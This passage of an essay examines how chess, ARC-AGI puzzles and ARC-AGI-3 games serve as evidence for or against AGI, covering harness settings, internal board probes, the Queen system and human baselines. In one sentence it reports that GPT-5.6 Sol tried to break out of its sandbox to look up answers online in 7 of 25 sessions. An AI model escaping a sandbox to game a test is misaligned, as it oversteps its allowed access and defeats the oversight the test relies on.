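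Even this simple test produced some false failures. An October 2026 audit found that several versions of Claude often reached their text limit without submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. Epoch AI now prompts a model to continue if its answer is cut off, and demands an immediate move if it reaches the limit. Overall scores stayed broadly similar after the change, so the text limit had not caused most of the earlier failures.

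A tester can also let a model keep its reasoning from one turn to the next. This probably matters in chess, because a player who has planned an attack would otherwise have to work out the plan again on every move. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns.

Another approach changes the position in ways that shouldn't affect the correct answer, or that should affect it in a known way. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* discusses tests that use transformed positions, illegal positions and different ways of writing down the board. If a model finds a winning move but misses the equivalent move when White and Black swap places, it was probably relying on a familiar pattern rather than a general grasp of the board.

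### Boards inside neural networks

Researchers can also check directly whether a network represents the board internally. They feed it the moves of a game and record the numbers that its internal layers produce. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict what is on each square from those numbers, and test the probe on games that weren't used to train it.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tried this on a small language model trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players flip each other's disks. The training data included no description of the board. A probe could still recover the position with few errors, and did much worse on an untrained network. Because a probe might pick up information that the network never uses, the researchers also edited the network's internal numbers to flip a disk. The network then predicted moves that were legal on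 the edited board instead of the real one.

In 2024, Adam Karvonen extended this to chess with a small model trained only to predict the next character in the text of chess games. A probe identified the contents of the squares correctly about 99 percent of the time. As in the earlier work, editing the model's internal board changed the moves it made.

These experiments refute the general claim that a network trained to predict text can't form a model of the board, but they don't show that GPT-5.4 has a good one. Karvonen's network was trained only on chess, whereas a general language model learns chess alongside many other subjects. Such a model's illegal moves are decent evidence that it sometimes fails to keep track of the board over a long game.

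Bhaskar and colleagues report a similar-looking result that proves much less. Their system reads the contents of the squares from inside Leela, a chess network, with 99.97 percent accuracy. But Leela receives the full board as input, so the result shows only that it keeps this information as it processes the board.

### Queen, a language model with a chess engine inside

Bhaskar and colleagues wanted a program that plays strong chess and explains its moves in English. Chess engines can't explain their moves, and language models explain fluently but play less well. Their system, Queen, connects a chess network to a language model. The chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, and plays at close to superhuman strength without searching ahead. The language model is SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose model with little or no special training in chess. Extra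 layers between the two give the language model access to the chess network's internal numbers as it writes.

Training began with those extra layers alone. Queen answered questions that a program could check, such as which piece stood on a square, where it could move and what the board would look like after up to eight more moves. Queen then learned from about 8,600 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of seven further rounds, it analyzed its three most promising moves and the positions they led to. Another language model combined these analyses into a better explanation for Queen to learn from. The chess engine Stockfish helped remove mistakes.

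Queen finished with a rating of 2697, about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro and close to that of the median grandmaster. The rating comes from only 32 games against eight engines, and by a rough calculation that ignores draws, it is uncertain by about 160 points either way. That is too little to account for Queen's lead over Gemini.

To see how much Leela contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues removed it from an early version of Queen and gave the language model a written list of the pieces and their squares. The rating dropped from 1782 to 514. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) attributes a drop of 2,183 points to removing the engine, but it subtracts 514 from 2697, Queen's rating after the seven rounds of improvement. Its figure therefore also includes the gain from those rounds.

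The 514 rating is also a poor measure of playing strength, because any player who loses all 32 games in this test receives it. The weakest opponent was rated 1978. Again ignoring draws, the Elo formula gives a player rated 1400 about a 70 percent chance of losing all 32 games. The puzzle results are better evidence that the language model played very badly without Leela. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake only 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent when Leela was attached.

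The language model also contributes to the play, because it has to learn to use the information from Leela. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept Leela but skipped the question-and-answer training, the system again lost all 32 games. Even with that training, Queen is weaker than Leela alone, whose rating Novaknown gives as 2987. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether Queen merely repeats Leela's choice, using 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 54 percent of them. But the choice hardly matters in such positions, so this doesn't show that Queen has independent judgment when the choice matters.

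Queen's explanations are a poor guide to how it finds its moves. Its first moves in the puzzles were better than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored lower than both on how accurately it used chess concepts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the grading, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61. A system can find a strong move one way and describe another, which is a reason for caution about Kelly's suggestion that Gemini's written thoughts about pawn structure and king safety reveal how it plays.

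Queen works fairly well as a way of getting explanations out of an engine, and Bhaskar and colleagues don't present it as a step toward AGI. It becomes a false pass if someone takes its rating as a sign that a language model's general abilities now extend to grandmaster chess, because its strength depends on a network that people had already trained for chess. A tester who saw only the moves and the fluent English couldn't know this, and might rank a four-billion-parameter model above Gemini for breadth of ability.

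### Who is playing when the model has help?

Queen has its engine built in, but most language models could get the same help by sending the position to Stockfish and playing the move it returns. They could also write their own chess program and let it choose the moves. What the result can show depends on whether any of this counts as the model playing chess.

| What the tester allows | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
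|---|---|---|
| The model chooses every move itself | It can play chess, which is evidence of breadth if nobody trained it specially for the game | It plays badly, provided that it could see the board and understood the format |
| The model can call a chess engine | It can use a tool | It can't use a tool that does nearly all the work |
| The model can write an engine | It can write a familiar kind of program | It can't do so in the time allowed, though it may play passably without one |
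| Developers build an engine in | The developers joined the parts successfully | The parts don't work together, as in Queen without its early training |

Chess tournaments ban engines because copying Stockfish's moves shows no skill at chess. But if AGI means doing most economically valuable work, banning tools makes little sense, since people use them at work all the time. A model that called an engine to analyze a customer's game would be doing the job properly, just as an accountant who uses a spreadsheet is. Under a definition based on learning new skills, calling an engine earns no credit for chess, because the model hasn't learned any chess.

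Failure is also more informative when the model can use a chess engine. A model that loses unaided may just be bad at chess, as many people are. But if it has Stockfish, knows how to call it and still loses to a beginner, it has failed at something most office workers could learn in an afternoon.

Writing a chess engine takes more ability than calling one, but chess engines are a standard programming project with plenty of published code, so a model may reproduce one without having worked out much about the game. The same problem came up with programs for the Tower of Hanoi. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) uses a less familiar task. Each model gets an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, and can improve it by running practice games and studying the results. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with nearly equal scores. The model doesn't play in the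 scored games, but it has to learn from the practice games. It seems to deserve credit for how its program plays, just as the engineers who built Deep Blue get credit for Deep Blue's win over Kasparov.

People have specialized parts too. The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces, but we still credit the person with recognizing a friend. So an engine inside a system isn't disqualifying just because it is specialized. Whether it counts against the system's generality depends on how the system came to have it. A person who plays chess well learned to do so with the same brain that learned to read and cook, whereas engineers chose Leela for Queen because they already knew that the task would be chess.

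A tester can deal with this by choosing the game only after the system is finished, as general game playing does. Everything in the system by then counts as part of it, including any engines, but its developers can't add more. McCarthy's imaginary chessboard, 8 squares deep and 32 wide, would be a good choice. Leela's input is always exactly 64 squares, so Queen couldn't receive the position. A model with no chess engine could read a description of the wider board and try to play on it, or write a program to do so.

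## Puzzle tests built to require adaptation

Developers can't prepare a system for a game they don't know about. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built a theory of intelligence around this idea in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and published a set of puzzles with it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now calls that set ARC-AGI-1. The foundation has since released ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, the collection of games that Donkers helped to develop. AI systems did very badly on each version at first and much better later. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model can do very badly or much better, depending on what its harness lets it remember.

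### Skill that developers can buy

The complaint that developers can "buy" skill with training data comes from Chollet's paper. Developers can also give a system skill by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did. ARC Prize argues that if a system starts with task knowledge that people lack, its score measures how cleverly the developers encoded that knowledge.

Chollet therefore proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, the formula in his 2019 paper is

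intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the final task differs from anything the system practiced. If two learners become equally good at a game, but one began with half the relevant knowledge and needed half the practice, that learner scores twice as high. A system that only has to repeat what it has seen scores zero, however well it performs. Deep Blue scores badly because its priors were enormous. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules, but its experience included 44 million games.

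Nobody can calculate the formula's value for a real system, because it uses a measure of information that no program can compute in general. Chollet's puzzles are a practical substitute. They are designed to give every solver the same small amount of experience and to require only "core knowledge", ideas that people have at birth or pick up very early, such as that objects persist, things can be counted and shapes can be symmetrical. The puzzles contain no English, since a written question would favor anyone who had read a lot of the language.

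This limits the knowledge needed to solve a puzzle, but a model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles still starts with more relevant knowledge than a person who has never seen one, and the score doesn't adjust for this.

### A small example

Here is an invented puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-1. Dots are empty squares, B is blue and R is red. The solver sees two examples of a grid before and after some change, and has to make the same change to the test grid.

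```
Example 1           Example 2           Test

. B .     . . .     . . .     . . .     . B .
. . .  →  . . .     R . .  →  . . .     . R .  →  ?
. . .     . B .     . . .     R . .     . . .
```

At least three rules fit Example 1: turn the grid upside down, move colored squares down two rows, or drop them to the bottom. Of these, only the last also fits Example 2. Turning that grid upside down would keep the red square in the middle row, and moving the square down two rows would take it off the grid.

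In the test grid, unlike in either example, both squares are in the same column, so they can't both go at the bottom. Most people would put the red square at the bottom and the blue one on top of it, because they know that solid objects stack. This is core knowledge, which people have without studying puzzles.

Real puzzles are harder, with grids of up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colors. A solver gets credit only if every square is right.

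ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps this format but more often makes the solver combine several rules or work out from context which rule applies. In a harder version of the example, blue squares might fall and red ones rise, except in grids with a gray border. People with no training could still solve every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the hidden puzzles.

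ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. Players get a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors and a set of permitted actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Nobody tells them what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. The older puzzles come with examples, but in the games players have to produce their own by trying things.

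The score compares the number of actions a player uses on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A player gets 100 percent only by finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. A low score can therefore mean that a system couldn't finish the levels, or that it finished some of them but used more actions than the baseline.

### What Chollet thought a score would show

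Before late 2024, language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent four years later. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet explains this by comparing such a model to a library of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a question, the model retrieves the program that fits and runs it. With enough training data it can reach any level of skill at any task, but it can't assemble a new program for a problem unlike those it has seen. On this view, a score near zero shows that a system has almost no ability to adapt to new problems, and a high score shows only that it has some, which is much less than AGI.

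If AGI means being able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, then failing these puzzles is fairly good evidence that a system isn't AGI, because an AGI should be able to solve a puzzle about falling squares. But this assumes the test is fair. A language model receives the grid as a string of text, in which two squares that touch vertically may be dozens of characters apart, so some failures could have come from misreading the grid.

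A high score is harder to interpret. Chollet mentions that programs had scored up to 50 percent years earlier through "basic brute enumeration", which means trying combinations of simple operations until one fits the examples. By the end of 2024, a large collection of programs from the Kaggle competition that used little computing power could together score 81 percent on the private puzzles. People had built those programs for ARC, so their success is weak evidence of what they could do elsewhere. A high score from a general-purpose model is better evidence of adaptability, for the same reason that a win at chess is better evidence of general ability if the system isn't a chess engine.

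In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, on 100 semi-private puzzles, which it keeps off the internet but shows to companies' models when it tests them. The model scored 75.7 percent when it generated 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent when it generated 1,024. At the prices ARC Prize later used, the 1,024-sample run cost $4,560 per puzzle, whereas people had solved the puzzles for about $5 each.

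OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so nobody could say how much of the score came from practice rather than the general ability Chollet wanted to measure. The semi-private puzzles were hidden, so practice can't have supplied the answers, but it could have taught the model which kinds of rule to look for. That is an advantage over a person who has never seen the format.

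Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but he also wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet", because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Even with the larger budget, it missed about 9 percent of the public puzzles. He expected o3 to score below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which was still in preparation.

Chollet treated the pass as evidence of one ability and the remaining failures as proof that a broader one was missing. This is consistent under his definition of AGI if the failures were real, but not under a definition that requires success on only most tasks.

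### Did the name promise more?

The name ARC-AGI invites people to think that passing the test means AGI. Chollet's 2019 paper called the puzzles ARC, and "AGI" was added later, around the time the prize began. But the paper did make large claims, suggesting that a program that solved ARC as well as people do would let anyone program a computer with a handful of examples, for a wide range of tasks that normally take human-like intelligence. ARC Prize still calls ARC-AGI "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". Someone who read these claims before o3's result could fairly feel that the foundation lowered the value of a pass once a machine had achieved one.

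Chollet replied that ARC-AGI is a research tool and "not an acid test for AGI", and that he and his colleagues had said so dozens of times that year. The 2019 paper also listed weaknesses in the puzzles, including that nobody had yet shown that scores predicted success at anything else.

The foundation can consistently say that a test measures progress toward AGI and that passing it isn't the same as achieving AGI. A runner's ten-kilometer time measures progress toward a marathon, even though finishing ten kilometers isn't finishing a marathon. The complaint is stronger against the word "only" and the name.

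Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud made a more serious objection in a 2025 paper subtitled *OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI*. They argue that ARC puzzles are unusual in that a machine can solve them by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. Suppose a program has 100 operations, such as "turn upside down", "drop to the bottom" and "recolor". It can chain together up to three of them in about a million ways. If it checks 10,000 combinations a second, it can test them all against the examples in under two minutes and keep any that fit.

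Most problems outside puzzles can't be solved by trying a huge number of possible actions and keeping what works. A doctor can't try a million treatments on one patient, and a person going through a divorce has no complete list of possible actions to choose from. Pfister and Jud believe o3 relies on this kind of massive trial, and they conclude that its method can't be a basis for AGI.

Pfister and Jud's objection fits the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles better than it fits o3. Brute enumeration scored 50 percent, which strongly supports what they say about the puzzles. Chollet also guessed that o3 searched through many possible lines of reasoning, but he admitted that outsiders could only speculate, and reasoning in ordinary language has no fixed list of operations.

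ARC-AGI-2 seems to be harder to solve by search. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that account for the examples, using hand-written pattern detectors to decide where to look. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of about a thirtieth of a cent per ten puzzles. That is a much smaller share than the 50 percent solved by brute enumeration, even though AlexNot's search is considerably more refined. The comparison is rough because the programs and puzzle sets differ.

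ARC-AGI-3 addresses the objection more directly. A player has no examples to check a guess against and no list of operations, and every experiment uses actions that count against the score.

### One model in four setups

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51 percent on the semi-private games. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the record to 7.8 percent. This was still low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, and people at OpenAI wondered why.

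Scores also depend on which games a system plays. The collection has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. Anyone can play the public games and adjust a system until it does well on them, so ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on them as a valid measure of progress, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The public games also seem easier. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on them and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones. Comparing a public score under one harness with a semi-private score under another therefore exaggerates the harness's effect.

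OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the model's attempts and reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

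OpenAI changed both settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and, when the record grew too long, summarized it instead of losing the beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than the leaderboard suggested, and it didn't publish a separate score for each change. But the comparison is clean, because the model and the games stayed the same and the new settings gave the model no information about how to play.

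The developer Jeremy Berman gave models a computer without internet access, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened so far, but no instructions for solving the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished 24 of the 25 public games in a single run and scored 96.2 percent. It wrote 269 programs, including programs that turned the grid into a list of objects in every game, programs that searched for good sequences of moves in 23 games, and working simulators of nine games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7 percent in the same setup and used about three times as many actions. In 7 of its 25 sessions, it also tried to break out of the sandbox and look for answers online.

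Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which directs a model to behave like a physicist. The model first decides which objects are in the grid and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves. With this harness and no changes to the models themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99 percent.

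| What GPT-5.6 Sol had to work with | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| Its own reasoning, and summaries of older material | 38.3% |
| A log and a computer on which to write programs | 73.7% |
| Schema, with directions to model the game as a program | 95.35% |

The last two rows are less comparable than they look, because the amount of reasoning the model could do per step differed and Schema's score benefits from reruns. If Schema scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran the game again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Suppose a system scores either 40 or 100 on a game, with equal probability, by luck alone. Its average is 70, but this rule would raise it to 85.

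ARC Prize's comparison is the best one because it used hidden games. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI's two settings do.

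| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The two scores usually quoted for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different levels of effort. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score (EconoTimes, 2026). At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 60 points.

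In the table, thinking longer before each move helped Astra a lot when it didn't have its earlier reasoning, but hardly mattered when it did. This would be expected if the model spent most of its effort under the Standard harness repeating reasoning it had already done. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at all four effort levels.

### False failures or borrowed ability?

The low scores may have been false failures, meaning that the models could learn unfamiliar games but the harness kept this from showing by making them forget. Alternatively, the harness may have supplied part of the ability, in which case the high scores are partly due to the people who built it.

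For GPT-6 Astra, the false-failure reading is much more convincing. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games or advice about how to play them. It gives the model back its own thoughts, which every human player in the comparison also kept. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, so its success didn't come from having unlimited tries. Since the games were hidden, OpenAI shouldn't have been able to tailor anything to them, although its servers process the semi-private games whenever its models play them.

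ARC Prize used a plain harness without tools because it exposes a model's weaknesses and treats every company's model alike, whereas companies tune their own software to their own models. This is a sensible way to compare models, but using the resulting score as evidence about what a model can't do is a problem.

But forgetting doesn't explain all of the early failures. With its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3 percent on the easier public games, somewhat below OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent for the average human tester. And the best score on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's own harness rose from 0.51 percent in March to 62.7 percent in September. Most of that rise must have come from better models, so much of the March models' failure probably did come from a lack of ability.

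Some high scores on the public games depended on outside help. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that a cheaper model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42 percent after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. Because the model had manuals to follow and didn't have to work out the games from nothing, its score is a false pass on a test of adaptation. In Chollet's formula, the manuals count as priors, and they supplied most of what the model would otherwise have had to learn.

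A harness can contain this kind of help without anyone writing a manual. ARC Prize's technical report on the games describes a harness that researchers at Duke University designed with a few public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the score stayed at 0. A harness that only removed an obstacle such as forgetfulness would probably have helped more evenly.

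Schema is harder to classify. It gives a model a method for investigating games but no information about any particular game. Working out such a method is a large part of what the games are meant to test. But schools give students similar help when they teach the scientific method, and we still credit the students with their discoveries.

In Berman's experiment, Claude Opus 5 built simulators and search programs without being told to, so at least that model didn't need to be given the method. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Berman's setup than with Schema, perhaps because Schema supplied something Sol didn't reliably do on its own, though second chances could explain some of the difference.

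Results also depend on the model, even with good software. Opus 5 and Sol were more than 20 points apart in Berman's setup. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two other harnesses from July 2026 that have models write code describing how a game works. One scored 78.4 percent on the public games, and the other scored 19.8 percent.

The simulators bring back part of Pfister and Jud's objection. Once a model has written an accurate simulator, it can try a million sequences of moves in simulation and play only the best. But to write the simulator, it has to discover the rules through real actions that count against it, without being given a list of operations. Pfister and Jud said the older puzzles did not require this discovery. The games are still unusually easy to simulate, because they have a small grid and rules that never change, so success at them is modest evidence of how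 well a model would handle a hospital or a divorce.

Astra's result also refutes Kamradt's premise that AI can't solve the foundation's games, at least for the semi-private ones.

### The results of December 2026

The fully private games and puzzles are the hardest to prepare for. Competitors submit their programs to Kaggle, which runs them without internet access, so large commercial models can't take part and no company sees the questions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the target for ARC-AGI-2 was 85 percent within limits on computing. Because this was the contest's last year, the grand prize would go to the top score even if no one reached the target.

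*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent. EconoTimes gives the same winning score in *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The winning score a year earlier was 24 percent. On the private ARC-AGI-3 games, the best entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent, and nobody claimed that contest's $700,000 grand prize.

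In one such entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Simon Frieder (2026) started from an open language model and shrank it to fit the permitted hardware. On the games, the model tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any programs worth reusing. It scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, which don't decide the prizes. Frieder credits many design and training choices working together rather than any single component.

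This makes it hard to tell how much of the adapting the model did itself. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, so it had to learn each one as it played. But Frieder knew what kind of test was coming and put a lot of effort into preparing for it, as the builders of general game players did. The same difficulty arises with a much smaller system. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The network is thousands of times smaller than LLaMa-3.1-405B and presumably can't do much besides grid puzzles.

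The commercial models' results on ARC-AGI-3 repeat the pattern from September. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a provider adapter and 70.3 percent with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2 percent, so which model adapts best depends on whether its reasoning is retained.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal says it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. A machine's failure on those tasks will count as evidence against AGI only if ordinary people can do them.

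## How people do on the same tests

Ordinary people fail many of the tests that researchers use to argue that a machine isn't an AGI. This is the most serious objection to treating one failure as decisive, because people are the standard example of general intelligence.

If passing a test is necessary for general intelligence, and people have general intelligence, then every person should pass it. If a healthy adult understands the test, tries hard and still fails, then either passing isn't necessary or that adult lacks general intelligence, and hardly anyone would accept the second conclusion. So failing a test can't show that a machine lacks general intelligence if ordinary people fail it too. The ARC-AGI tests are good for applying this rule because researchers have given all three versions to hundreds of people.

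### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It means that at least one person can finish each game, which doesn't imply that one person can finish them all. If ten people take a test of ten puzzles and each solves a different one, the group solves 100 percent, but each person scores 10 percent.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first human scores on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles came from two people, who solved 97 and 98 percent. This shows that one person can solve nearly all of those puzzles, but the sample is too small to show how well people do in general.

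For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) hired 1,729 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most got $10 for five randomly chosen puzzles, with three tries at each. Workers solved 47.8 percent of the public evaluation puzzles, the harder of two sets, on the first try and 64.2 percent within three. Across both sets, all but 10 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person, although only about ten people tried each puzzle.

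On the harder set, a third of the workers solved everything they tried and 16.7 percent solved nothing. Bad luck can't explain so many zeros, because if every worker had a 64 percent chance of solving each puzzle, only about 0.6 percent would miss all five. Either people differ a lot in ability or some workers weren't trying. About a quarter of the workers left before the end, and 9 percent of the wrong answers were copies of a grid already on the screen. LeGris and colleagues warn that the average shows how paid internet workers do at a certain rate of pay, and isn't a fixed measure of human ability.

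For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 people in person. It paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They solved 62 percent of the test grids they attempted. ARC Prize then dropped puzzles that fewer than two people had solved, and the success rate on the final set was 66 percent. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background made no clear difference to how well people did. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Kamradt says that the average person scored 66 percent, but that five to ten people together would find every answer.

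The ARC-AGI-3 testers played at a center in San Francisco and were paid about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 testers, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Testers had one attempt at each game, and staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes. About ten people tried each game. If fewer than two of them finished every level, the designers revised or dropped the game.

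This rule lets in some games that most people can't finish. If only one person in five can finish a game, there is a 62 percent chance that at least two out of ten testers will.

In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tested one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tested another did. Only six games had more than half of their testers finish. The hidden games are harder than the public ones for people too.

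| Test | Participants | Individual results | Group results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation puzzles | 946 online workers | Solved 64% of puzzles within three tries | Only 5 of 400 puzzles defeated everyone |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 people, in person | Solved 66% of the test grids they attempted | Every puzzle had at least two solvers |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 10 to 54 people per game, in person | Finished the game in 42% of attempts | Every game had at least two finishers |

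These results weaken some arguments that an AI lacks general intelligence because it fails a task. When allowed more computation, OpenAI's o3 missed about 9 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024, while the average online worker missed 36 percent. The model had been trained on similar puzzles, but if missing some puzzles ruled out general intelligence, most of the workers wouldn't have it either.

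Chollet's complaint was more specifically that o3 failed very *easy* puzzles. This is a better argument, because requiring a general intelligence to solve puzzles that nearly everyone can solve doesn't rule out ordinary people. For 22 of the evaluation puzzles, every worker who tried the puzzle solved it, so those are the natural candidates. But ten workers are too few to be sure that nearly everyone can solve a given puzzle. If 20 percent of people would fail it, there is an 11 percent chance that all ten workers solve it.

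Models fell much further short on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Every leading model scored below 1 percent, while OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. The harness and the choice of games account for part of that gap, but ARC Prize did not create it by comparing the models with unusually talented people.

### GPT-6 Astra and the median tester

A score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't represent a typical person. For each level, ARC Prize ranks only the people who completed it, by how many actions they used, and takes someone near the middle as the baseline. If four out of ten people complete a level, the baseline is the third best of the ten. Few of the testers could have matched the baseline on every level.

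GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 percent of levels. If ARC Prize also left people who failed a level out of that median, the figure understates Astra's lead over a typical tester.

The comparison also favors Astra in some ways. The $5 bonus rewarded people for finishing games, not for using fewer actions, so they had little reason to think before pressing a button to see what it did. People also had about 20 minutes per game, while the score doesn't count the time a model spends thinking between actions. So the result is good evidence that Astra plays these games better than most people, but it doesn't show that Astra would beat the best human player on each level.

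### A typical adult, an expert or all of humanity

Someone who says that an AGI must match people could have any of three standards in mind. The machine might have to do what a typical adult can do, match a competent expert in every field, or match anything that any person or group has achieved.

The same loss at chess can be decisive under one standard and irrelevant under another.

| The machine's failure | Typical adult | Expert in each field | Humanity taken together |
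|---|---|---|---|
| It can't follow the rules, even after lessons | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| It loses to a good club player | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| It loses to Magnus Carlsen | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, since most grandmasters would lose too | Counts |
| It loses to Stockfish | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, since no person can beat it |

Gemini 3.1 Pro meets the first standard for chess, but not the second if "expert" means the median grandmaster.

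Even the typical-adult standard has to allow for some failures. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and 95 percent of adults can do each one. If success on one task were unrelated to success on another, only 0.6 percent of adults could do all 100. The real figure would probably be higher, since people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, but many adults would still fail at least one, such as telling left from right or reading a map. A machine that failed a couple of the 100 tasks would be doing as well as many adults.

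No human meets the expert standard, but that doesn't make it a bad one, since AGI could reasonably mean something broader than one person's general intelligence. But if AGI is defined this way, failing the test doesn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence, because people who have general intelligence also fail it.

The third standard is even stricter, because people have done things together that no individual could do, such as building an airliner. Under this standard, one loss to Carlsen proves that a machine isn't an AGI. But we learn very little about the machine from that, because nearly everyone who has ever lived would also lose to Carlsen.

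Kamradt told Scientific American that we don't have AGI as long as "humanity in general" can find problems that humans can do and AI can't. If one person's success is enough to show that humans can do a problem, his criterion is close to the third standard. In practice, ARC Prize requires two of about ten members of the public to succeed. That requirement is much lower than Carlsen's level but still well above what a typical tester achieved on many of the games.

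### Could people do it if someone taught them?

Someone who thinks every AGI must play chess can reply that adults who don't play could still learn. This changes the test from what a system can do now to what it can learn. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI partly by whether they describe systems that can do tasks from the start or systems that can learn to do them.

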